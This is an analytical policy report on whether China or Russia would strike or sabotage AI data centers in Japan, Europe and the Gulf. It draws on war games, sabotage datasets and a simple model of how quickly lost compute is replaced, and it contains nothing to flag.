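The best-known Chinese text on strategy is *The Science of Military Strategy*, which China's National Defense University revised in 2020. Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core textbook on planning and fighting wars for senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military. The English version in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series is a machine translation, so its exact wording may be unreliable. The book is evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers, but it is not a list of targets, and the PLA's current strategic guidelines are secret.

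According to Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a study for the think tank RAND, the PLA expects to win a modern war by paralyzing the "operational system" that lets enemy forces work together, instead of destroying those forces one by one. *China's New War Strategy Is More About Confusing Enemy Forces*, in The National Interest, quotes a line describing war as "a clash between opposing operational systems". Wuthnow's briefing slides, *PLA Systems Attack*, summarize Engstrom's account and list five key systems: command, firepower strike, information confrontation, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support.

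In *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), the US Army's training command (TRADOC) expects the PLA to disable command posts first, then advanced weapons, then support systems, and finally to target the enemy's morale. Information networks are a top priority because Chinese forces regard them as an army's central nervous system. The paper is an American reconstruction of the Chinese concept, written to help US soldiers train against a realistic opponent.

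The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, finds that recent PLA texts allow precision strikes on targets "in all depths" outside the immediate combat zone. It estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500–2,000 nautical miles from China, far enough to cover all of Japan's main islands. It lists air bases, radar sites, missiles, space assets and communications facilities as examples of targets for a missile and air campaign against Taiwan.

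Commercial data centers don't appear in that list, in TRADOC's sequence or among the five key systems, so an analyst can only infer that they would be targets. That inference is fairly strong for a data center that American forces use to pick targets or process intelligence, because it would be part of the command or intelligence system, but much weaker for one that serves Japanese banks. The Pentagon report does describe PLA writers as expecting a "national total war" between whole national systems, civilian as well as military, so almost anything valuable could be a target. But it also describes PLA guidance to moderate escalation and keep a war short. The doctrine is broad enough to justify either striking a data center in Japan or leaving it alone.

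The evidence about American bases is firmer. In 2017 Shugart, then a US Navy officer, published satellite images of a missile test range in western China. They showed what looked like targets modeled on the harbor at Yokosuka, the Japanese port where the US Navy bases an aircraft carrier.

### What players did in the war games

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a CSIS report, describes 24 runs of a war game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. The invasion failed in most of the games. Under the default assumptions, Japan let American forces fight from their bases in Japan but kept its own forces out of the war unless China attacked Japan or those bases.

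The Chinese teams usually attacked bases in Japan. They did so in two of the three games with default assumptions, in all of those with assumptions tilted toward China, and in both of those with assumptions tilted toward the United States. Many waited at first, partly to keep Japan out of the war and partly to save their missiles until they would do the most damage. Meanwhile, American aircraft crowded onto the Japanese bases and used them to attack the invasion fleet. When the Chinese teams struck, they destroyed hundreds of American and Japanese planes on the ground.

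The strikes brought the surviving Japanese forces into the war, and Japan's submarines were especially useful against Chinese ships. Even so, China did worse in the games where it did not attack Japan. Cancian and colleagues conclude that attacking made military sense, though the game did not include the long-term political damage.

In one of the default games, the Chinese team struck the American air base on Guam, which is American territory, but did not attack Japan. This is some evidence against the weak-link claim. Attacking Japan was more dangerous in that game because it would have added another navy and air force to the enemy's side. The comparison is limited because the United States was already fighting and Guam is a remote island with a large military base. A strike on the American mainland would be a much bigger step.

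A study by the Stimson Center, another think tank, helps explain why airfields come first. It estimates that if China devoted its missiles to runways, it could close airfields in Japan for at least 11.7 days and those on Guam and the Pacific islands for at least 1.7 days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Report highlights vulnerability of US military airfields in Indo-Pacific* (2024). China could stop aerial refueling for much longer. In the default CSIS games, the loss of China's landing ships often settled the invasion after about ten days, so the closures in Japan could last through the decisive part of the war.

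China would gain nothing comparable by destroying a data center. The CSIS team judged each game by whether Taiwan stayed autonomous, and AI research that pays off in six months wouldn't help sink landing ships in the second week. But the games cover only the first three or four weeks of fighting. If the war lasted a year, computing power would matter more to both sides, and a war around Taiwan would also cut off the supply of replacement chips.

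The players were not PLA commanders, and Cancian and colleagues caution that Japan's moves reflected the preferences of American players. A real Japanese government might hold back more of its forces, and China would then lose less by attacking Japan than it did in the game.

China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading it. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes a later CSIS game about a blockade, with scenarios ranging from China boarding ships to a wider war. Attacks on American bases in Japan occurred only in the scenarios closest to a wider war. China could maintain a blockade for months without needing to close any Japanese runways, and its reasons for sparing Japan's data centers would then last for months too.

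### Spare Japan or bring it into the war?

Beijing's main decision about Japan is whether to tolerate American aircraft flying from Japanese bases or to attack the bases and fight Japan too. Data centers matter to this decision only at the margin. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose sparing Japan is worth 0 to China, destroying the aircraft and runways there is worth 100, destroying some data centers is worth 5, and Japan's entry into the war is worth −60.

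| China's choice | Value of the damage | Cost of Japan's entry | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spare Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike only data centers | 5 | 60 | −55 |
| Strike only bases | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Strike both | 105 | 60 | +45 |

Once China has decided to strike the bases, also striking the data centers improves its payoff by 5. Striking only the data centers leaves it 55 worse off than doing nothing. If such a strike might not bring Japan into the war, China's expected loss is smaller, but it would gain only if the chance of Japanese entry were below about 8% (5 divided by 60).

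The model still makes starting with data centers look better than it would be, because it leaves out surprise. In the CSIS games, China did so much damage partly because the aircraft were parked close together. A missile attack on a data center near Tokyo would warn every air base in the country, and the Americans and Japanese could start to disperse their planes. Japan would also enter the war with its air force intact. Striking a data center would be a particularly bad move while China was holding back and waiting for the bases to fill up.

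China's best outcome would be for Japan to bar American combat flights altogether. In one deliberately extreme CSIS war game, Japan did so, American bombers were out of action too, and China won. The agreement on American forces in Japan requires "consultation", which many Japanese officials take to mean that the United States must ask permission before flying combat missions for any purpose other than defending Japan. American officials tend to think that they only have to inform Tokyo. As long as Beijing saw a fair chance that Japan would refuse permission, it would have a strong reason not to damage anything there, because a hesitant Japanese government might agree to the flights after an attack on a data center.

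Worsening relations between China and Japan have made a refusal look less likely. On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could amount to a threat to Japan's survival. Such a threat is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally under attack. China responded with diplomatic and economic pressure, and in December Japan accused Chinese fighters of aiming their fire-control radar at Japanese aircraft near Okinawa.

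China has less reason to hold back from attacking Japan if it expects Japan to fight anyway. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that Japan would join the war even if left alone. The model then subtracts only 30 from the payoff of attacking Japan, because half of the time Japan would have joined regardless. Striking the air bases now has a payoff of 70, while striking only data centers has a payoff of −25. Even at 90%, striking only data centers would bring a small loss, while striking the bases would have a payoff of 94. As Japan's entry becomes more likely, an early attack on the bases therefore becomes tempting long before an attack on data centers alone makes sense.

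### How much would a later strike on data centers escalate the war?

After an attack on the bases, a strike on a commercial data center would be a fairly small further step. China would already have killed American and Japanese troops, and neither government would still be deciding whether to fight. Iran was similarly already at war when it hit Amazon's buildings.

China would still run some risk of retaliation against its own data centers. Cancian and colleagues advise American planners not to count on striking mainland China, because a president might refuse permission for fear of escalation with a nuclear power. A Chinese attack on civilian data centers in Japan would make it easier for a president to approve an attack on civilian data centers in China. China would have more to lose in such an exchange, since it has more than a tenth of the world's AI compute and Japan has only a small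 share.

For a rival already at war, though, striking a data center in Japan would be far less dangerous than striking one in Texas, because a strike on Texas would bring the fighting to the American mainland. The weak-link claim is correct to this extent, but it applies late in a war and to a country with little frontier computing.

Military use could also make a data center a higher-priority target. The CSIS team considered letting American and Japanese warplanes use large civilian airports, which would spread the aircraft out and force China to use more missiles, but would also give China a reason to attack those airports. Running American military software in a commercial data center could likewise give China a reason to attack it.

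### Hacking, cutting cables and missile strikes

China could try to disrupt computing in Japan without firing a missile. A cyberattack is the easiest method to deny and the hardest to treat as an act of war, although the United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could in some circumstances count as an armed attack under their treaty. The Pentagon report notes that Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have already gained access to critical infrastructure in the United States, so the hackers have no particular need for a Japanese target.

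The effects of a cyberattack might not last long. In its war game, the CSIS team allowed each side cyberattacks that were "significant but not magical". For example, the United States could cut power to some Chinese ports, reducing the number of troops and supplies they shipped by 20% for one turn, or about half a week. Hackers might do longer-lasting harm by stealing or corrupting an AI model. The team had no access to classified information about cyber weapons, so it may have underestimated their effects. But according to the Pentagon report, the PLA is likely to have trouble combining cyberattacks with its other operations, because it lacks combat experience and reorganized its cyber forces in 2024.

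Cutting undersea cables could disconnect a data center in Japan from American users without harming its chips, while customers in Japan might notice very little. Fishing boats and anchors often break cables, so an attacker could claim the damage was an accident. After two cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands broke in February 2023, the islanders had very poor internet service for weeks. Taiwanese officials said Chinese vessels were responsible but couldn't show that the damage was deliberate. Japan has far more cables than Matsu, so losing one or two would mostly slow traffic down. A cable on the open seabed is also outside Japanese territory, so it is less clear that the US-Japan security treaty would apply.

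Missiles could destroy the chips themselves, but they would leave little doubt about who was responsible. If China still hoped to keep Japan out of the war, it would therefore be more likely to hack the data centers or cut their cables. Missile strikes would become plausible only after it gave up that hope.

Even then, China might not want to use its best missiles on data centers. In the CSIS games that favored the United States, Chinese teams fired all their long-range missiles at air bases in Japan and Guam, although the fighting lasted only about a week. In the longer games that favored China, they used up their ground-launched conventional ballistic missiles and had only a third of their long-range cruise missiles left. If another strike on an airfield were worth 8 in the model, China would gain more from it than from striking a data center worth 5. Cheap drones weaken this argument somewhat,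 because a few of them put Amazon's buildings in the Gulf out of service for months.

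## Would Russia attack data centers in Europe?

Russia is more likely to burn or hack a data center in Europe than to bomb one. It does consider some data centers worth attacking with missiles. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks had targeted a Ukrainian government data center. By then, Ukraine had moved much of its government data to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe. Russia kept bombing Ukraine but did not fire missiles at the data centers abroad that held this data.

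Inside NATO countries, Russia mostly relies on sabotage by people it can disown. In Europe, the weak-link claim therefore depends more on the risk that nobody could prove who started a fire at a German data center than on the risk that the United States would not retaliate for an open attack on Germany.

### How much sabotage is there?

CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* counts attacks and plots in Europe between January 2022 and March 2025 that had physical effects or were meant to. CSIS required at least three credible sources for Russian involvement, direct or indirect, and left out disinformation and most cyberattacks. It found three attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. About 27% hit transport, and another 27% hit government targets such as military bases. Another 21% hit critical infrastructure, which includes undersea cables, and 21% hit industry, especially arms companies.

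The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, recorded 16% more sabotage in the 12 months to September 2026 than in the year before, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks doubled from seven to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11. The IISS dataset also includes activities such as reconnaissance and intimidation, and that broader total fell, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). Arson made up 16% of the broader total, which implies roughly 90 incidents of all kinds in the year. Of these, 28% targeted military industry, 22% transport and 7% energy.

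The totals vary widely by source. Seth Jones of CSIS found only four acts or attempts in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Two other research groups, ICCT and GLOBSEC, found more than 110 between January and July, according to ICCT's *In the Media* (2025). The extra month can't explain the gap, but CSIS's stricter rules probably explain much of it, since ICCT and GLOBSEC counted attacks by anyone with links to Moscow.

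| Source of the count | Period | Incidents | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 3, 12, 34 | Physical attacks and plots, with three sources for Russian involvement |
| Jones, in Small Wars Journal | January–June 2025 | 4 | Russian sabotage and attempts |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | January–July 2025 | Over 110 | Sabotage and attempts by people with links to Moscow |
| IISS, in The Insider | October 2025–September 2026 | About 90 (implied) | All Russia-linked operations, including reconnaissance |

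Comparing years within one dataset is safer than comparing different datasets. By that method, sabotage rose steeply until 2024, fell in early 2025 and has since risen again.

### Who set the fires and damaged the cables?

The closest known case to an attack on data centers in allied countries is a series of fires at Starlink ground stations, which connect the American company SpaceX's internet satellites to networks on the ground. On 23 September 2026, a fire damaged the station at Wola Krobowska, south of Warsaw. A Polish minister quickly suggested that it was hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war. Olech (2026), in *Starlink station fire in Poland*, cautioned the next day that the suggestion still needed evidence.

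By mid-October Poland had issued arrest warrants, Germany was holding two suspects, and the minister who oversees Poland's intelligence services said there was "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was responsible (ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026)). In December prosecutors charged the two men, both Turkish citizens, with acting for Russian intelligence. The prosecutors said the aim was to disrupt Starlink in Central and Eastern Europe, above all in Ukraine, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Prokuratura* (2026). German authorities are separately investigating a man suspected of hiring them. The Insider reports that Starlink stations in Bulgaria and Lithuania also burned, and that Lithuanian police linked all three fires to the same group. No court has yet tested the evidence.

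Courts have settled even less about damage to undersea cables. On Christmas Day 2024, the oil tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland, damaging a power cable and several data cables. CSIS reports that several European government agencies considered the damage sabotage by Russia's "shadow fleet", the ships it uses to evade sanctions. Finland charged the captain and two officers, who denied wrongdoing. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters, so the trial never established whether the crew acted deliberately.

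A month later, in January 2025, the cargo ship *Vezhen* damaged a data cable between Sweden and Latvia. Swedish prosecutors soon ruled out sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. CSIS nevertheless mentions the ship in its account of Russian attacks on infrastructure, along with a 2024 explosion at a BAE Systems arms factory in Wales, though it notes that the company found no evidence of sabotage. Even a careful dataset may therefore include some accidents.

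Of two attacks on European electricity in the winter of 2025–26, the one with the clearer connection to AI was probably not Russian. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. The power stayed on. Poland blamed Russia, but the security company ESET and Poland's cyber response team attributed the attack to different Russian hacking groups. On 3 January 2026, arsonists in Berlin cut off power to about 45,000 households, some of them for days. A far-left German group claimed that attack and complained in its statement about the energy AI uses.

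Russia makes attribution harder by hiring outsiders. Before 2022, Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents recorded by the risk firm Dragonfly, but since 2024 they have carried out fewer than one in ten (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). Some recruits do not know whom they are working for. In the IISS data, 16 of the 29 incidents in Poland ended in arrests, but an arrest doesn't necessarily reveal who gave the order.

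### Can 32 allies agree on a response?

These acts suit salami tactics because each one is too small to provoke a strong response. NATO decides by consensus, so any of its 32 members can block a joint response, and a reluctant government could easily justify doing so after a small fire of uncertain origin.

In the model of the attacker's choice, suppose a fire is worth 2 to Russia. There is a 50% chance that investigators will convincingly blame Russia, and if they do, there is a 20% chance that the allies will agree on sanctions that do it 15 units of harm. The overall chance of punishment is 10%, so the fire has a payoff of 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.5. Ten such fires have a total payoff of 5, the same as the single open strike on an allied site in the earlier example. But if repeated fires made the allies angrier and raised the chance of punishment to 20%, the payoff of each fire would fall to −1.

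NATO has made statements that could have this effect. In 2014 the allies declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, their promise of mutual defense, and in 2016 they said the same of hybrid warfare. In 2021 they added that the cumulative effect of several cyberattacks might amount to an armed attack, which would let them judge each attack as part of a campaign instead of alone. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, they promised a "united and determined response" to any deliberate attack on their critical infrastructure. Under all these statements, the allies would decide case by case how to respond, and they have never invoked Article 5 over sabotage or a cyberattack.

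NATO's response has been more modest. In 2024 it expressed deep concern about Russian sabotage. After the *Eagle S* incident it began Baltic Sentry, an operation that uses ships, aircraft and drones to watch over cables and pipelines. Patrols like these are a form of deterrence by denial, and they don't punish Russia for damage already done.

In the most serious recent test, a drone carrying explosives landed near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport on 4 August 2026 and failed to detonate. Germany investigated for nearly a month before blaming Russia. It then closed a Russian consulate, ended the leases of a Russian cultural center in Berlin and tightened checks on Russian travelers (Höller, 2026, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*). A headline in ntv's *Antwort auf Leipzig* (2026) quoted a description of the response as "just above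 the threshold of doing nothing". Vladimir Putin accused Germany of falsifying the evidence.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the evidence clear and promised full solidarity (Anadolu's *NATO expresses solidarity with Germany after alleged Russian 'hybrid attack' in Leipzig* (2026)). The allies discussed the attack, but not under Article 4, the treaty's duty to consult, according to MOZ's *Anschlagsversuch auf Flughafen Leipzig* (2026). Poland and Estonia had both invoked Article 4 in September 2025 after Russian drones and fighter jets entered their airspace, and allied aircraft shot down some of the drones. Allies seem to respond more firmly when they can see at once who is responsible, though the response also depends on the attacked government.

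CSIS argues that Russia stepped up its attacks partly because it faced so few consequences, and recommends tougher sanctions, cyber operations against Russian targets and action against the shadow fleet. *The Danger of Standing Still* (Burchell, 2026), a later CSIS commentary, also calls for Europe to penalize Russia instead of relying on resilience. Many governments fear that this would lead to worse attacks.

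Russia has faced only weak punishment for its sabotage campaign, but the campaign still hasn't succeeded. Salami tactics work only if the small gains add up to a large one, and the IISS finds that sabotage has neither significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine nor persuaded European governments to abandon it. European defense spending grew by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025, although Russia's open war in Ukraine is surely a bigger reason for that than the sabotage.

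### Does any of this point to AI sites?

Russia's record of attacks in Europe gives almost no support to the idea that it would attack data centers there to slow American AI. Most of its known targets are connected to Ukraine, such as arms factories, railways and a military base where Ukrainians were learning to operate American tanks. CSIS found no attacks in Hungary or Serbia, which gave Ukraine little help. A rival worried about AI would choose its targets differently, and Europe has little frontier compute anyway.

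The evidence better supports a narrower fear, that Russia might sabotage a data center because it helps Ukraine fight. The Starlink fires suggest that American ownership would not protect such a data center. Cole reports that in November 2026, Britain's defense ministry and its domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned companies that support Ukraine's military to expect more sabotage. That warning would apply to a cloud region that ran software for the Ukrainian army, whether or not it had advanced AI chips, but not to an AI campus that trained chatbots.

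Hackers can reach data centers in Texas as well as in Europe, so hacking is not a particular weakness of data centers in allied countries. Groups linked to Moscow have burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires by attacking industrial systems in the West, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026).

One episode suggests that Russia distinguishes between American and European victims. In July 2024, incendiary parcels caught fire at DHL shipping hubs in Germany, Britain and Poland. A Polish prosecutor concluded that this was a test for parcels that would later go to the United States and Canada. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that President Biden's advisers had privately warned Moscow about the plot, and that the parcel fires had stopped. Other sabotage in Europe continued. If the warning worked,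 it deterred a threat to planes bound for America without protecting warehouses in Europe, which is roughly what the weak-link claim predicts. But the exposure of the plot and the arrests that followed could also have ended it. Russia also has reasons to concentrate on Europe that are unrelated to American retaliation, because the supply routes to Ukraine run through it and recruits are easier to find there.

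The risk to AI sites would be much greater if Russia and NATO went to war. PRIF Blog's *Not Yet War, but Peace Long Gone* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether the present attacks are preparation for a wider conflict or the conflict itself. In an open war, Russia would no longer need to hide its role, and a large data center would be easy to find. As in Japan, though, air bases and ports would probably be hit first.

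## Would losing computing abroad slow American frontier AI?

Losing data centers abroad would probably delay American frontier AI by days or weeks. Companies worldwide are installing new AI chips so fast that the lost ones would soon make up a small share of the total, and the leading American developers appear to do their main training at home. These developers depend much more on a few chip plants in Asia than on data centers abroad.

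### How long would it take to make up the loss?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose the stock keeps growing smoothly at a continuous rate g, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If today's stock is 1, the world would have had e^(gt) after t years without the attack. With the attack it has e^(gt) − f, because builders still install all the new chips they had planned. The stock is back at its old level when e^(gt) = 1 + f, so the recovery time in years is

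t = ln(1 + f) / g

If the stock triples every year, g = ln 3, or about 1.10. Replacing a loss of 10% of the stock then takes 32 days, and replacing a loss of 25% takes 74 days.

Growth now looks a little slower than that. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If additions keep growing steadily, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate. At 2.5×, g is about 0.92, and the recovery times rise to 38 days for a 10% loss and 89 days for a 25% loss. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* separately estimates that total capacity grew 2.6× in the past year, which gives nearly the same recovery times.

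A developer cares more about when it will have enough compute for its next model than about when the world gets back to today's level. The delay in reaching that later target is shorter, because the lost chips would have been a smaller part of the total by then. For a target that the world would otherwise reach in T years, the delay is ln(1 + f × e^(−gT)) / g. The last column of the table uses a target of 2.5 times today's stock, which is one year away at the current growth rate.

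| Share of world compute lost | Recovery time at 3× a year | Recovery time at 2.5× a year | Delay in reaching 2.5 times today's stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (about the size of Stargate UAE when complete) | 7 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 32 days | 38 days | 16 days |
| 18% (everything outside the United States and China) | 55 days | 66 days | 28 days |
| 25% | 74 days | 89 days | 38 days |
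| 50% | 135 days | 162 days | 73 days |
| 90% | 213 days | 256 days | 122 days |

The 18% row overstates the compute at risk in allied countries, because it includes Malaysia, India and every other country outside the United States and China. Even so, losing 18% would do much less damage than the kind of attack whose probability Delaney estimated, in which China sets American AI back by at least six months. At 2.5× growth, an attacker would have to destroy 58% of the world's compute to set the stock back six months.

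Destroying a single site in Texas with the same number of chips would also delay American AI by only days. A rival would therefore gain little from bombing one data center in either country, and it is hard to see why it would accept even a modest risk of American retaliation for a delay of about a week.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that construction everywhere else continues on schedule, not that anyone rebuilds the burned site, which could take a year or two. (OpenAI's first phase in Abilene took 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and that was fast.) It also treats all compute as interchangeable and leaves out old chips that owners retire.

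The assumption about construction is the most doubtful one. An attack could frighten lenders and insurers, as the Iranian strikes did in the Gulf. If it cut growth from 2.5× to 1.5× a year, a 10% loss would take 86 days to replace instead of 38, and the slower growth would soon reduce computing capacity by far more than the loss of the chips. But investors who became afraid to build in Abu Dhabi would not necessarily be afraid to build in Ohio. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) suggests that the United States might eventually absorb data centers diverted from Europe and Asia, though a shortage of suitable sites would probably slow construction worldwide somewhat.

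Losing Gulf investment might matter more than losing Gulf data centers. The same analysis rates the importance of Gulf data centers to AI as "medium" and that of Gulf capital as "medium to high". Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, and a long war could cut off the oil revenue that funds those investments. But total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most of it comes from the American technology giants and the bond market.

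The answer could also change by 2030. Losses take longer to make up when compute grows more slowly, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep expanding at their recent pace for more than a few years unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The foreign share could rise at the same time. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were together aiming for 8–10 GW of AI capacity when the war began, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. If they had 10 GW of the world's 50 GW, and compute were growing by only 1.5× a year, it would take 164 days to make up for losing all of it. That combination is possible but unlikely. Epoch AI was skeptical that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers.

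### What if an attacker destroyed most of the compute?

A simulation published in 2026 tested much larger attacks on compute in the United States and China. It measured how much later the victim could train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence.

The simulation uses the researcher Romeo Dean's forecast of world compute growth. It uses Epoch AI's data on chip clusters for each country's share and how concentrated its chips are. It also includes a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that links growth in compute to progress in software, because the simulation counts "effective compute", which rises with better algorithms as well as with more chips. A new algorithm that needs half the computation to reach the same result doubles the effective compute of every chip already installed.

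In the mildest scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50–90% of a country's existing compute had very little effect on when it reached superintelligence, because most of the compute that will matter does not exist yet. This is also why the delays in the table's last column are so short. Destroying the leading chip plants produced a peak delay nearly ten times as long as destroying existing compute did.

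Attacks on chip plants and attacks on data centers work best at different times. Attacks on chip plants are most effective early, before developers have installed the chips they need. By the time a rival had clear evidence that superintelligence was close, most of those chips would already be running. Attacking both the plants and the data centers did not raise the peak delay much, but it remained effective for longer. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the existing compute and then 90% of whatever comes online each month. That slowed development much more. But an attack in the last year before superintelligence did not delay it by more than three years in any scenario.

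The victim can also adapt by giving its surviving chips to one developer. In the simulation, the leading laboratory gets 90% of them, stops serving customers, and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip plants, and after some milder attacks it leaves the laboratory with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the leading developer has 15% of American compute and uses half of that for research, roughly as OpenAI did at the end of 2025. Its research then uses 7.5% of American compute. If an attack destroys 90% of American compute and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of the rest, the developer has 9% of the original total. If it uses all of that for research, its research has more compute right after the attack than before. The attack would still do harm later,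 because the developer had expected its supply to grow.

The weakest attack on data centers in the simulation destroys half of a country's compute, and the attacker would have to hit dozens of targets to cause a delay of several years. A rival that avoided American soil could destroy every data center in Europe, Japan and the Gulf without doing close to that much damage.

### How well do the simulation's assumptions hold up?

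The simulation's geographic split of compute is reasonable. It starts with 14% of world compute in China and lowers this to 9% by the time of the strike, on the assumption that tighter controls will cut off some imports and smuggling. That is close to Epoch AI's latest estimate of about 10%. The count of targets is less reliable because nobody has a complete list of AI data centers, so the simulation extrapolates from the sites Epoch AI has found.

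The assumption that the victim keeps building at full speed probably makes the delays too short. The simulation's author concedes that private investors would be reluctant to invest and that the government might have to pay instead. The government could well do so after an attack on the American mainland, but it probably would not need to after an attack on a few foreign sites.

Reassigning nine-tenths of a country's chips within a month also looks optimistic. The owners would go to court, and software written for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Google's or Amazon's. But developers already move between suppliers more easily than one might expect. Anthropic uses all three kinds of chip, and in 2026, without government compulsion, it agreed to rent from its competitor xAI all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as Epoch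 AI describes.

The results are most sensitive to the software model, which assumes that AI systems will increasingly speed up AI research, so that algorithms improve quickly even after chips are lost. If progress depended more on running large experiments, losing chips would cause a longer delay, and the three-year ceiling might be too low. This uncertainty matters a lot for a plan to destroy 90% of American compute, but much less for a loss of 2% or 10%, where the simple formula gives a short delay even without better algorithms.

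### Where do American developers train their models?

The available evidence suggests that developers don't do their most important work abroad. Since August 2024, the world's largest AI data center has always been in the United States, with the record passing between sites in Tennessee, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio. Epoch AI named Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in November 2026. A foreign site could matter more than its size suggests if a developer did its most important work there.

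| Developer | Main known sites | Compute in December 2025, in H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas, and rented capacity elsewhere | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed; uses part of Google's fleet | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana, and rented capacity elsewhere | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Not disclosed; uses part of Meta's fleet and rented capacity | 1.0 million |
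| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Memphis, Tennessee | 0.6 million |

The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and have wide uncertainty ranges, especially for Google DeepMind. No published evidence places any of these developers' leading training runs outside the United States. Some could still be abroad, since developers rarely announce where a run takes place, and Google and Meta could use chips in many countries. But the lack of evidence makes it unlikely that a rival could find a decisive training run in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi today.

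Final training runs are also only part of the work of developing frontier AI. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final runs. A developer that lost a foreign site could therefore protect its research by cutting back on service. If it had an even split and lost 10% of its compute, it could keep all its research going by reducing service by a fifth. Customers would get slower answers or tighter limits, and the developer would lose revenue it needs to buy its next chips.

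OpenAI expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, as Epoch AI supposes for illustration, Stargate UAE's full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about 8% of the total. With capacity growing 2.5× a year, OpenAI would make up for losing the site in about 32 days. The loss would mainly affect OpenAI's products if the site served Emirati ministries and businesses. OpenAI still had no lease there in mid-September.

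The five leading developers in the table probably had less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and after an attack they could also try to rent some of the rest. But by May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which suggests that little capacity was idle. A developer that needed more quickly would have to pay for compute that someone else was already using.

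If a foreign site did hold frontier work, a rival could try to steal from it instead of firing missiles at it. Brookings notes that such sites contain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, and that a thief or an insider could copy them. A rival that is behind in AI might gain much more from stealing a model than from destroying the site.

### Why would losing the chip plants be worse?

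Bombing a data center destroys existing chips, which subtracts a fixed amount from the stock in the formula. Closing the chip plants reduces g, because those plants make all the chips that would replace the ones destroyed.

Losing most new chips would delay growth in computing more than losing the same share of existing ones. Suppose an attack leaves every data center standing but stops 90% of new chips from arriving, and the remaining deliveries keep growing 2.5× a year. After t years, the stock of chips relative to today's is 1 + 0.1 × (e^(gt) − 1), where g = ln 2.5. It reaches 2.5 times today's level after about three years instead of one, a delay of two years. Destroying 90% of existing chips while new ones keep arriving as before would delay the same target by only four months.

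Chip production is also extremely concentrated. According to Lawfare, virtually all of the chips behind the leading AI models are made in Taiwan. An AI chip consists mainly of a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and advanced packaging that joins them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors and, according to Epoch AI, essentially controls the packaging too. Three companies make the memory: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron.

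AI chip designers could cope better with losing some advanced wafers than with losing packaging or memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, so they could outbid phone and laptop makers for what was left. But they used over 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. With almost no other buyers to outbid, they would lose nearly one AI chip for every one that those plants failed to package or supply with memory. Memory also rose from about half of an AI chip's component costs in early 2024 to around two-thirds by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

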